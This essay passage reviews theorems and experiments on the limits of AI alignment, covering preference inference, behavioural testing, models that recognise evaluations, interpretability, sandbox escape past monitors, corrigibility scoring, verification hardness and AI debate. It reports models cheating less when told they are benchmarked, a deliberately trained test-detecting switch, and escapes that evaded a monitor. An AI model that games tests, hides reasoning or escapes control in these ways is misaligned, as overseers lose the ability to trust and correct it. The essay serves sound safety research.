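At least for these random programs, the obstacle therefore comes from adversarial cases rather than typical ones. Pérez-Acle does not claim that programs written by AI agents resemble the random ones. An agent that wanted to get harmful code approved would have a reason to look for the cases that defeat a gatekeeper. A bounded test that approves whatever looks safe so far offers no guarantee against such an agent. A one-sided check still does, because it blocks any program that is too complicated to verify, and the agent then has to write something simpler or supply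 a proof.

As with Paxos, this protection requires an exact description of what must never happen. In Pérez-Acle's model, that is opening the safe. Nobody has such a description for misalignment, and even a verifier that could overcome Rice's theorem would need one.

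## Systems and values that behaviour alone cannot tell apart

Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper can read the code of every program it judges, but people usually have to judge a person or an AI model by its behaviour. An observer cannot respond differently to two situations that look the same, which is also why the two generals problem is unsolvable. If the two situations require different actions, any fixed rule is wrong in at least one of them. If the observer chooses at random instead, the probabilities of acting correctly in the two situations add up to at most 1, so in at least one of them the observer is right at most half the time.

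In alignment, the observer may be an AI system trying to learn what people want, or a developer trying to learn whether a model is safe.

### Three explanations of a cup of tea

One way to give an AI system good goals is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the system infers what people want from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone is not enough to infer what people want if they may be irrational in unknown ways.

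The model describes a person in two parts, a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The reward function assigns each action in each situation a number for how much the person wants it. The planner turns a reward function into a policy π, which specifies what the person does in every situation, so *p*(*R*) = π. All the person's rationality, biases and habits are in the planner. The observer sees only π and has to work out both *p* and *R*.

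Suppose Nora could have tea or coffee every morning and always has tea.

| Explanation | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Choose the highest reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Choose the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Have tea, whatever the rewards |

All three explanations predict the same behaviour, but a robot shopping for Nora would act on her rewards. It would buy tea under the first, coffee under the second, and whichever was cheaper under the third.

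The same three explanations exist for any behaviour, however complicated. The rational one gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else. The anti-rational one negates those rewards and has the planner pick the action with the lowest. The indifferent one sets every reward to zero and has the planner specify the whole policy. Any reward function fits any behaviour, because some planner produces that behaviour whatever the rewards are.

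More observation would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the whole policy. Asking Nora what she wants would not help either, because her answer is also behaviour, and an anti-rational Nora who wanted coffee would ask for tea.

Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever the robot does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss. With two drinks to choose from, the robot can keep its average loss to exactly half of that maximum by tossing a coin.

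### Why simplicity does not settle it

Occam's razor is the principle of preferring the simplest theory that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann found that it does not rule out an anti-rational Nora, even though that theory seems contrived. They measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that produces it (its Kolmogorov complexity).

Suppose the true planner and reward function take a million lines of code. If we put a minus sign in front of the rewards and another in the planner, the two cancel out, and the new pair produces the same behaviour from the opposite values. The new pair is barely longer than the true one, so simplicity cannot distinguish what people want from its opposite.

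The indifferent explanation may be even shorter. Any program that contains a planner and a reward function can be turned into a program for the behaviour by adding one step, which applies the planner to the rewards. Adding one more step, which sets the rewards to zero, turns a program for the behaviour into an indifferent explanation. The indifferent explanation is therefore never much longer than the shortest explanation of any kind. The same argument applies to the rational explanation in which the person wants everything she does.

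These proofs assume a programming language in which such steps are short. Someone could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character, but they would have to know that explanation first. Counting a program's running time as well as its length makes no difference.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any explanation people would accept as reasonable is much longer than these three, because it has to separate mistakes from wishes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable explanation has to specify how much of each price was a mistake. People from different cultures make such judgments differently, as does the same person at different times, which suggests that the answer cannot be found in the behaviour alone. This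 conjecture is unproven, but the argument about minus signs does not depend on it and is enough to show that simplicity cannot pick out the true values.

### Assumptions that would help

People often agree about what someone wants and when that person has made a mistake. If the theorem is right, they must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and building them into an AI system is one way to change the model.

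We can rule out two of these explanations with the weak assumption that people do better, by their own values, than they would by acting at random. If Nora's choices beat random ones under some reward function, they do worse than random under its opposite, which rules out the anti-rational explanation. The indifferent explanation fails because no choice beats any other if all rewards are zero. But the assumption doesn't rule out the explanation in which she wants everything she does. By that account, a beginner who loses her queen at chess wanted to lose it, and a helpful assistant would have helped her lose it sooner.

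A stronger assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often but make random errors. RLHF normally relies on this assumption, since the Bradley–Terry formula describes a noisily rational choice between two answers. The assumption accounts for occasional slips, but mistakes that always go in the same direction get interpreted as preferences. For example, someone who buys cigarettes every day while trying to quit would seem to want to smoke.

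Other researchers have modelled particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred them together with a person's preferences. This works only for the biases included in the model. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a wrong model of people can lead a system to make disastrous decisions with high confidence.

Manipulation is a more worrying case. Suppose a shopping assistant shows people an advertisement and they buy the product. The advertisement may have told them about something they wanted, or it may have overridden their judgment without changing their wishes. Both explanations fit the sales figures. Armstrong and Mindermann add that a system could identify people's wishes correctly and still have a reason to override their decisions. In their model, if people are less than fully rational, a system that can control their choices completely will satisfy their wishes better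 by doing so. The model assigns no value to people making their own decisions, so a reward function that is correct in this sense would not rule out manipulation.

### Passing every test

A developer who wants to know whether a model is safe also has to infer something hidden from behaviour. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers a developer who can observe only the model's inputs and outputs during tests. The model may receive a signal *z* that is correlated with being tested, such as a phrase in its instructions. A hypothesis θ describes how the model would behave in every possible interaction, for every value of *z*. The theorem makes three assumptions:

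- The developer observes only a finite set of interactions.
- Some of the hypotheses allow the model's behaviour to depend on *z*.
- Two different hypotheses agree on all the interactions in the tests and disagree on others.

Suppose one hypothesis says that a model is safe, and another says that it behaves well only in tests. If both give every possible set of test results the same probability, no analysis of the results can show which is true.

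The proof is short because the third assumption already supplies the look-alike pair. The theorem does not show how likely a given model is to be the unsafe one. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges this limit, calling the result conditional and denying that good behaviour implies deception or that tests are useless. The proof also doesn't need the second assumption, because a model that doesn't know it is being tested can still fail on an input that nobody tried.

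Random sampling is unreliable when a model can recognise tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of real conversations. If it cannot tell tests from real use, a thousand test conversations drawn at random from real use will reveal the problem with a probability of 99.996 per cent, but if it can, even a million tests may reveal nothing.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that cross a grid containing deadly lava. Guardrails are always present in the tests, but only half the time in deployment. One agent avoids the lava everywhere, while another takes a risky shortcut when it detects too few guardrails. In 100,000 runs each, both agents failed fewer than one test in 10,000. In deployment, the agent that always avoids lava failed 0.024 per cent of the time, and the one that takes the shortcut failed 48.4 per cent of the time.

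Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on about 1,500 examples to output the label "refuse" when its instructions stated that it was under evaluation and "comply" when they indicated real use. With the original wording, the model gave the right label every time on new requests. When the instructions were reworded, it was right in only 16 per cent of cases and output "comply" just once in 2,880 attempts, because it had learned to react to particular words.

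The experiment shows that a language model can contain such a switch. The training examples explicitly rewarded the switch, so the result is not evidence against the hope that training favours simpler models without one, though Santos-Grueiro treats it as such. Evidence about whether ordinary training produces such a switch has to come from models that developers trained for other purposes.

### Models that recognize tests

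The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests new models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which, in 96 per cent of cases, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This does not yet show that the model can tell tests from real use, because it might suspect a test just as often in real use. If so, a model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test would nearly always behave well.

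In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, Chow (2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no recognition of tests to nearly the American level within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting way to cheat. In some runs, peralice added a line at the start of the instructions stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57 per cent of runs without the line and 53 per cent with it. For Fable 5.2, the rate fell from 34 per cent to 7 per cent.

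Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated on most of the other tasks that peralice and colleagues built as traps, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with exploitable flaws. peralice calls these results very tentative, since they come from a couple of days' work, and the main comparison uses a single task whose instructions explicitly mention the measurement. Still, the results fit the pattern that would make Santos-Grueiro's theorem matter in practice, in which a model does the same task differently when it sees a sign that someone is measuring it.

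### Looking inside

Both theorems concern an observer who sees only behaviour, so the natural way around them is to give the observer more information. Unreliable hints about crashes were enough to get around the FLP theorem, and even unreliable evidence about a system's internals may be useful here.

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that he will. She takes the same action in both cases even though her rewards are exact opposites.

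If Alice were a program, someone could read her code to see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. This works only if the part labelled as an estimate from the cards really is one. A human brain or a neural network has no such labels, so the observer has to find out what each part represents.

The easiest extra information to get from a language model is the reasoning it writes before it answers, but newer models can do more without writing anything down. A Chinese news report on AISI's findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), states that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems, without written steps, that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The models AISI had tested before could only solve problems that would take such a student at most about 6 minutes. AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor,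 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the same trend as a reason for Anthropic's researchers to read models' activations directly. Activations are the lists of numbers a neural network computes as it processes text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to translate them into words using two copies of the model. The first writes a description of an activation, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry much of the information in the activation.

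Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output never mentioned one. Automated auditors given the method were also better at finding what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

However, the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true. A description could help the second copy and still mislead a human reader, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their main findings with other methods. According to Lindsey, Anthropic already uses tools of this kind to monitor deployed models, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

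Anthropic's team has also moved away from its older aim of explaining a model's mechanisms completely, which has proved difficult. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The older aim matters to anyone who wants a guarantee, because a partial explanation can turn up evidence of a hidden switch but cannot prove that there is none.

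Reading activations also requires that the safe and unsafe models differ in their internal activity on interactions the developer observes during testing, a condition Santos-Grueiro states. Such a difference is plausible for a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test, because the recognition has to happen during the test. A model that fails in unfamiliar situations may show nothing unusual until it encounters one.

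### Knowing how the model was trained

Anyone who read Santos-Grueiro's training examples would have found the switch at once, because each request appeared with both labels. Most training leaves no such obvious trace, but developers can compare a model with an earlier version of itself. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared individual neurons in models before and after further training and found that this helped an auditor uncover hidden behaviours.

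They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the training methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A model that has lost a fact and one in which the fact is only hidden can give the same answers in a test, so ordinary research produced this look-alike pair.

Comparing a model with an earlier version assumes that the earlier version does not already have the problem. Knowing what the training rewarded is not enough to identify the model's goals either, because they may differ from what its developers rewarded. Armstrong and Mindermann raise a similar objection to explaining human biases as good solutions for the environments in which humans evolved. This explanation, they object, assumes that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which is certainly false.

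### Tests that resemble real use

Santos-Grueiro proves that a model's behaviour can differ between tests and real use only to the extent that the model can observe cues that distinguish them. If there are no such cues, the model must behave the same way in both, on average.

Suppose half of a set of conversations are tests and half are real, and nobody who saw everything the model sees could sort them with more than 51 per cent accuracy. Then the rate of any action by the model can be at most two percentage points higher in the real conversations than in the tests. If the gap were larger, guessing "real" whenever the action occurred and "test" otherwise would sort the conversations with more than 51 per cent accuracy. This limit is useful for common faults but weak for rare disasters, since two per cent of a million conversations is 20,000.

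It is also hard to establish how well a model can tell tests from real use. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) shows that behavioural tests can put a lower limit on what an examinee can distinguish, but an upper limit depends on the examinee's cooperation. A model that could tell tests from real use might answer at random when a developer asked it to sort them. So to set an upper limit, the developer has to assume either that the model is trying its best or that people have noticed every cue it could use.

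Monitoring a model during real use avoids this difficulty, because a monitor can check each action and block it before it does harm, but the monitor has to distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones. In an AISI experiment that 凤凰网科技 describes, models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 per cent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. AISI tested a version without its usual safeguards, and the 45 per cent figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which the model refused to try. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions, so a stronger sandbox may make escape harder and also make attempts easier to recognize.

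## Alignment that is possible but too costly: agreement, oversight and corrigibility

No procedure can correctly answer every case of an undecidable question, however long it runs. For an intractable question such a procedure exists, but the time, memory or communication it needs grows so fast that nobody can use it on large cases. Suppose a panel has 100 switches, and someone wants to know whether any setting of them opens a vault. Trying every setting would answer the question, but there are about 10^30 of them, and a machine that tried a billion every second would take 40 trillion years.

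With ten switches, the same machine would finish in about a microsecond. So making an intractable problem smaller can be enough to solve it, as long as people shrink the part that drives up the computing time.

### The price of agreement

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, models alignment as a conversation. People and AI systems, all honest and perfectly rational, exchange messages until their estimates are close. The cost depends on six numbers:

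- *M* is the number of objectives. Each objective gives every possible state of its task a value between 0 and 1.
- *N* is the number of agents, counting people and AI systems together.
- ε is the largest difference between two agents' estimates that still counts as agreement.
- δ is the probability with which they may miss that target.
- *D* is the number of possible states of a task.
- ν measures how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are. It is 0 if they start from the same beliefs.

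The agents agree if, for every objective and every pair of agents, the two expected values differ by at most ε with probability greater than 1 − δ.

*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an earlier version of the work, describes the exchange between a person, Alice, and a robot, Rob. Suppose a delivery is worth 1 if the customer is at home and her dog is indoors, and 0 otherwise. Alice knows that the customer is at home, and Rob knows that the dog is indoors. Each thinks the fact the other knows is as likely to be true as false, so both start with an estimate of 1/2. Alice sends Rob her estimate. She would have sent 0 if the customer were out, so Rob infers that the customer is at home, raises his estimate to 1 and sends it to Alice. She can then infer that the dog is indoors, so she raises her estimate to 1 and they agree.

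They agreed quickly because they started with the same beliefs about what they could not see. Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that two agents who start with the same beliefs need only on the order of 1/(δε²) messages to agree, however many states there are. Nayebi drops this assumption, since nobody can expect an AI to start with the same beliefs as every person it works for.

Without it, there are objectives and initial beliefs for which every method of reaching agreement needs at least on the order of *M* *N*² log(1/ε) bits. This is roughly what it would cost every agent to send every other agent one number per objective, written to a precision of ε. The bound counts communication, so it holds even if the agents have unlimited computing power. The formula leaves out a constant factor. If that factor is 1 and ε is 0.01, the minimum grows as follows:

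| Objectives | Agents | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 130 |
| 1 million | 2 | 27 million |
| 5 | 1,000 | 33 million |
| 5 | 8 billion | 2 × 10^21 |
| 2^100 | 2 | 3 × 10^31 |

Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable, but only the last row of the table supports this. The amount of communication needed grows in proportion to the number of objectives, so one person and one AI could agree on a million separate values by exchanging about three megabytes. Communication becomes impossible only if the number of objectives is exponential, for example if there are as many objectives as states. The theorem does not show that people have that many values, and nobody could hold 2^100 independent values in their head.

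The number of objectives also depends on how people count them. In a diagram, Nayebi counts harmlessness as a single objective, although it covers a large part of morality. Including everyone more clearly increases the communication required. With five objectives and the world's population, the minimum is about 33 gigabytes per person, though a representative sample of a thousand people would avoid most of this.

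A second lower bound depends on the number of states, *D*. It applies to agents who first build a shared set of initial beliefs by a particular method, and whose odds shift by at most a fixed factor with each bit they receive. These agents need at least on the order of *M* *N*² (*D*ν + log(1/ε)) bits. If 100 yes-or-no facts describe a task, *D* is 2^100, and two agents with ν of 0.1 need more than 10^29 bits even with a single objective. Keeping the list of objectives short is therefore not enough, and the agents would have to restrict the task or start from much more similar beliefs.

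Agreement is still always possible in this model. Nayebi gives a method that takes at most on the order of *MN*²*D* + *M*³*N*⁷/(ε²δ²) messages.

For agents with limited computing power, who estimate one another's beliefs by sampling, the guaranteed running time is absurdly long. In an example with two agents, one objective and very loose tolerances, the number of steps has about 19 trillion digits. But this is an upper limit for one method, which also has to make the agents' conversation nearly indistinguishable from one between perfect reasoners. It shows that this method is useless, but a faster one might exist.

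Agreement in this sense also does not guarantee alignment. Two agents can agree on a mistaken estimate, and an AI that knows exactly what people value may still not act on those values.

### Rare states that nobody samples

Suppose two agents' beliefs differ only because one of them gives slightly more probability to a rare, dangerous state. Nayebi proves that agents who learn about each other by sampling may need on the order of 1/ν samples, where ν is the size of that difference, before they can usefully send their first message. For a state with a probability of one in a million, that means about a million samples. A hundred thousand samples would miss the state nine times out of ten. In the worst case Nayebi constructs, the difference shrinks exponentially with the number of states, so the number of samples needed grows exponentially.

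Nayebi concludes from this that reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what people wanted, is "globally inevitable". Training pushes a model towards whatever scores highest, including states where the score is wrong because nobody checked them. A one-in-a-million state can therefore matter more than it would if it came up only by chance.

The theorem is about sampling, but some safeguards do not rely on sampling. The range check in Agarwal's experiment, for example, covered infinitely many inputs with one calculation. A model may also behave well in a state that nobody tested. "Inevitable" is therefore too strong, but Nayebi is right that developers should search deliberately for dangerous states instead of trying to cover all states evenly.

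### Five ranked scores

If a long list of values is impractical, developers could choose a short one. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes a list for corrigibility, the property of accepting correction and shutdown by the people responsible for a system. Nate Soares and colleagues had set out five criteria in 2015: a corrigible system shuts down when asked, does not stop people from pressing the off switch, does not try to get itself switched off, builds only successors that obey the same rules, and otherwise pursues its task.

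Nayebi first proves that no single reward can guarantee all five in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments, the system can permanently replace its reward with a larger constant, and some disasters earn a positive reward. A system that maximizes reward then has a reason to tamper with it. Nayebi's alternative is to add up five scores with decreasing weights:

1. Deference: 1 for proposing an action and waiting for approval, −1 for acting without approval or shutting itself down.
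2. Switch access: a penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: 1 if everything the system says is true, −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: a penalty for changing how well various other goals could be achieved.
5. Task: the ordinary reward for being useful.

Suppose the weights are 40, 30, 20, 10 and 1, and the task reward lies between −1 and 1. A lie reduces the total by 40 points, because the truthfulness score falls from 1 to −1, while a better task reward can add at most 2. Nayebi proves that, in a single-round game, a system that maximizes the total always waits for approval, leaves the switch alone and tells no lies. Within those limits, it does its task as well as it can.

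The weighted total is still a single number, so five scores alone don't explain how the design avoids the first theorem. The design also changes the assumptions, because the scores reward waiting directly and nothing in the new game can overwrite them. Nayebi is therefore relying on neither the system nor anyone else tampering with the scores.

Real scores would be learned and imperfect. Nayebi proves that the probability of a violation in one round is at most a constant times the planning error plus four times the scoring error. This limit is about 2 per cent with the weights above, a low-impact penalty of at least 0.5 for anything irreversible, and planning and scoring errors of 0.01 each.

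This condition is demanding. The scoring error applies to the weighted total, and the weights add up to 101, so each score has to be right to within about 0.0001. It must also be that accurate in every possible state, because the theorem uses the largest error anywhere. The paper's abstract instead describes the error as a mean square, which is a kind of average. A score that is nearly perfect on average can still be badly wrong in a rare state, and Nayebi's sampling result concerns such states. Nayebi accepts that accurate scores are the main problem left and calls it an ordinary one of data coverage and generalization. That description seems optimistic given how strict the condition is.

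### More than one round

Nayebi extends the result to systems that act over several rounds and can create other agents, which inherit the same five scores. The guarantees in this setting are much weaker than the paper suggests.

The theorem uses a discount factor γ, which is how much a reward in the next round counts compared with the same reward now. Three safety margins must each exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest possible total score. One of the margins is always smaller than the fourth weight, and the largest total is more than four times that weight, because the first three weights are each larger. The condition can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is below 1, so γ must be below 1/9. A system that counts the next round's rewards at less than a ninth of their value now has little reason to plan. No choice of weights can satisfy the condition when γ is close to 1, although Nayebi suggests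 widening the gaps between the weights in that case.

The upper bound on the probability of a violation also grows at least ninefold each round. For ten rounds, the bound is more than 387 million times the error.

Two further guarantees are very weak. The first limits loss of control, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. If no other violation occurs in *T* rounds, the chance that this measure exceeds λ is at most e^(−λ²/(2*T*)). Since λ cannot usefully exceed 1, this limit is never below about 61 per cent. The second guarantee, that the system does people more good than harm, applies only if there is no error at all and every round achieves the best possible task reward.

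For now, the strong result covers only one decision by one system. These results don't show that the design fails over many rounds, and a better proof might give useful limits.

The paper's claim to offer the first implementable framework for corrigibility is also debatable. Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) described a safety layer for utility-maximizing systems, proved that it works in a large set of "non-hostile universes", and tested it in a simulator. Holtman warned that a hostile universe may contain forces strong enough to break the layer.

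### What a corrigible system leaves to people

Nayebi proves that being corrigible and being beneficial are independent. A system that asks before every action is corrigible even if its owner approves a disastrous plan, and a system that ignores its off switch might happen to do good.

To show that corrigibility implies benefit in the single-round game, Nayebi adds two assumptions from work by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt. Vigilance means that the person says no whenever the action looks worse than shutting down, given everything she has seen. Caution means that shutting down at the start does no harm on average, which would be false for a system flying an aircraft.

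Staying vigilant takes the person a lot of effort. The truthfulness score covers only what the system says, so a system that says nothing gets full marks, and the person must work out for herself what its silence might mean. She must do this for every action, because the design never lets the system act without approval. A developer who relaxed that rule to save her time would lose the guarantee.

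Corrigibility is therefore a narrower requirement than alignment. It ensures that people can stop an AI if they want to, but they may not stop a harmful one, because they haven't noticed the harm or because its owner wants the harm. An aligned system would behave well even without the checking that a merely corrigible one needs.

### The cost of verification

Nayebi also asks whether anyone could verify an arbitrary system if attackers had replaced its five scores. Whether such a system will ever violate corrigibility is undecidable, for the same reason as in Rice's theorem. But Nayebi claims that a randomized algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether the probability of a violation within a fixed number of steps is exactly zero.

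*The Alignment Trap* gives a reason to doubt this. It proves that verifying a system's safety on every input is coNP-complete. coNP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "no" has a short proof. Here, that proof is a single harmful input. "Complete" means that a fast method for this problem would yield one for every problem in the class, and nobody has found such a method.

The proof takes a logical formula with, say, 100 yes-or-no variables and constructs a system that causes harm exactly when its input makes the formula false. The system is safe if and only if the formula is true for all 2^100 inputs, and checking that is a coNP-complete problem.

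The same construction applies to Nayebi's claim. The environment sets the 100 values at random, and the system disables its off switch if they make the formula false. If only one combination of values makes it false, a million simulated runs would find that combination with a probability of less than one in 10^24. A fast method that could always distinguish such a small chance of a violation from zero would let randomized computers solve every problem in NP quickly, which few computer scientists think possible. Simulation can establish weaker claims, such as 95 per cent confidence, after 300 runs without a violation, that the probability of a violation is below 1 per cent.

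*The Alignment Trap* states four assumptions:

- The AI can implement any yes-or-no function on a large finite set of inputs.
- It counts as safe only if no input at all leads to catastrophe.
- A higher error rate never means a lower risk.
- As AI becomes more capable, society's tolerance for catastrophic error shrinks towards zero.

The theorem about verification depends on the first two. The others are there to explain why people would insist on near-perfect safety.

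The paper claims that its barrier also applies when people tolerate some errors, such as one in a billion. But its theorem covers only tolerances below the smallest nonzero error rate a system can have, which means allowing no errors at all. With 100-bit inputs that are all equally likely, that rate is 2^−100, far below one in a billion, and it falls further as systems become more complex. Three billion random tests without a failure would give 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion, provided that the tests resemble real use and the system cannot recognize them. Running that many tests would be expensive but possible.

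One objection to such tests is that a powerful AI does not meet inputs at random. *The Alignment Trap* argues that such an AI would search for the cases where its constraints fail, making every deployment a worst case. This is a good argument for guarantees that hold for every input. But the hardness result also concerns the worst case over systems, and a fast one-sided check avoids it by rejecting any system it cannot verify.

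The paper also claims that safe systems are so rare among all possible systems that they have zero volume, so a random search would never find one. But in its own experiment, 186 of 50,000 simple policies drawn at random (0.372 per cent) had a hazard probability below 1 per cent. At that rate, a random search would find one in about 270 attempts on average.

### Letting two systems argue

A judge who cannot search through 2^100 cases may still be able to settle a question by listening to two AIs that can. Suppose a vault has 100 on-off switches, and one AI claims that no setting of them opens it. If this is false, the second AI only has to name a setting that works, and the judge can try it.

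Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems through such debates in 2018. The method also works for questions without a single decisive counterexample. Suppose the question is whether the first player can force a win in a game that lasts 100 moves, with two options at each move. A judge would have to examine 2^100 lines of play to check them all. Instead, one debater plays for the first player and the other for the second, and the judge only checks who won, which answers the question if both play perfectly.

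In this way, a judge with limited computing power can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit. This includes every problem in coNP and, most theorists believe, many harder ones. According to the earlier version of Nayebi's agreement paper, cross-examining the debaters extends the method to NEXP, a class believed to be larger still.

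The result assumes debaters who play perfectly and a human judge who always evaluates the final step correctly and without bias. Finding the best moves may take exponential time. In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a version for debaters with realistic computing power. Nayebi objects that this version leaves out tasks where an AI can find a good strategy but cannot justify it in a record short enough for a person to check.

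A more serious problem came from experiments with people, which Irving described on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes had pairs of people debate the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. Barnes fixed several flaws in the rules but got stuck on one. A dishonest debater could give a long, complicated argument that was wrong somewhere, although neither debater knew where. The honest debater could only say that there was probably a mistake, and the dishonest one could reply that an opponent who knew of a mistake would point it out.

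Researchers call an argument obfuscated when it contains a false step that an honest debater can't locate. If an argument has a thousand steps and only one is false, an honest debater who has to pick at random has a one in a thousand chance of finding it. The theorem about PSPACE is unaffected because perfect debaters would always find the false step, but real systems aren't perfect debaters.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 to deal with this. The prover breaks a claim into smaller ones. The estimator gives each a probability, so it does not have to know which one is false. If it gives each of a thousand independent claims a probability of 99.9 per cent, the chance that all of them are true is about 37 per cent, and the argument no longer looks convincing.

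The guarantee requires a stable conclusion, one that small errors in these probabilities hardly change. Even an honest argument fails this condition if it needs every one of a thousand steps, because small errors across the steps can add up to a large change in the conclusion. Prover-estimator debate therefore works better for claims with plenty of independent evidence than for claims that rest on long chains of reasoning. In the 2026 interview, Irving still said that there was no good solution to obfuscated arguments, and that other methods that use AI systems to help supervise AI systems could run into the same problem.

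In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Hilton, Marie_DB, Irving and colleagues (2025) write that debate would need good human input and guarantees that the models explore enough strategies during training, as well as a solution to obfuscated arguments. With all of these, they argue, debate would solve outer alignment, the problem of rewarding the right behaviour.

Experiments with current models give little evidence about whether debate will work for much stronger ones. According to Irving, the models' exchanges lose accuracy after a couple of turns, while people can argue productively for hours. He also warns about weak supervision in general. A Go program trained only to beat a weak opponent learns tricks that work on that opponent, then loses badly to a strong one. A debater trained to convince a weak judge might learn similar tricks.

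### Out of whose reach?

In August 2026, Irving debated these issues with Eliezer Yudkowsky for 90 minutes at a conference called ILIAD III. gustaf (2026), in *Transcript*, records that they began by taking turns to state beliefs, raising or lowering a hand to show how far they disagreed. Yudkowsky expected aligning superintelligence to be too hard for today's institutions or any much like them, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

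Yudkowsky's claim is about what existing institutions can manage, so an aligned superintelligence could still be possible even if he is right. No theorem about bits or computing time can settle his claim. Irving can disagree with him without thinking that present methods are good enough. He told 80,000 Hours that nobody can yet prove, even in a toy setting, that having models supervise themselves as they grow stronger would work. His new organization, Resolution, looks for such proofs and for the obstacles to them.

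Irving also expects that the training methods that work may be slower and more expensive than those that don't. He mentions methods two to ten times slower, a slowdown unrelated to exponential growth. Companies racing one another might still refuse to use such methods, but Irving thinks even a little coordination by governments could be enough to get them adopted.

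## When a new goal no longer covers the original danger

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a privacy standard for databases that publish statistics about people, such as a census. Under this standard, nobody should be able to learn anything about an individual from the database that they could not have learned without it. Dwork (2006), in *Differential Privacy*, proved that no useful database can meet this standard, a result she had worked out with Moni Naor. She then replaced it with a standard that databases can meet, and stated explicitly what the new one leaves out.

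### Terry Gross's height

Suppose a woman's exact height is sensitive, and a database publishes the average height of women of each nationality. Someone who has heard that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman can look up the average and work out her height. The hint is almost useless without the published average. This leak happens even if Gross's record is not in the database.

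Dwork's general proof shows that a hint of this kind exists for any database that gives its users information they could not predict. Suppose the database will publish a figure that ends in 7, and Gross's secret is the digit 4. Someone who knows both adds them to get 11, drops the tens and passes on the 1 as a hint. The hint fits every possible secret equally well for anyone who can't guess the published figure, but anyone who has the figure can add 10 to the hint and subtract 7 to get 4. Blurring the published figures a little does not help, because the hint can include enough extra information to correct for the blur.

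A database that publishes nothing, or only random numbers, meets Dalenius's standard, so the theorem needs a condition that excludes useless databases. Encryption meets a similar standard and is still useful, because the recipient has a key that an eavesdropper lacks. A public database has no such key, so honest readers and attackers get the same figures. For the same reason, the AI in Mattsson and colleagues' theorem could not keep its public advice from attackers.

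### What differential privacy promises

Dalenius's standard concerned everything a reader might learn about a person. Dwork's concerns only the difference that the person's own data makes. Let K be a method of answering questions that involves some randomness. K gives ε-differential privacy if, for any two databases D₁ and D₂ that differ in at most one record, and any set S of possible answers,

Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S].

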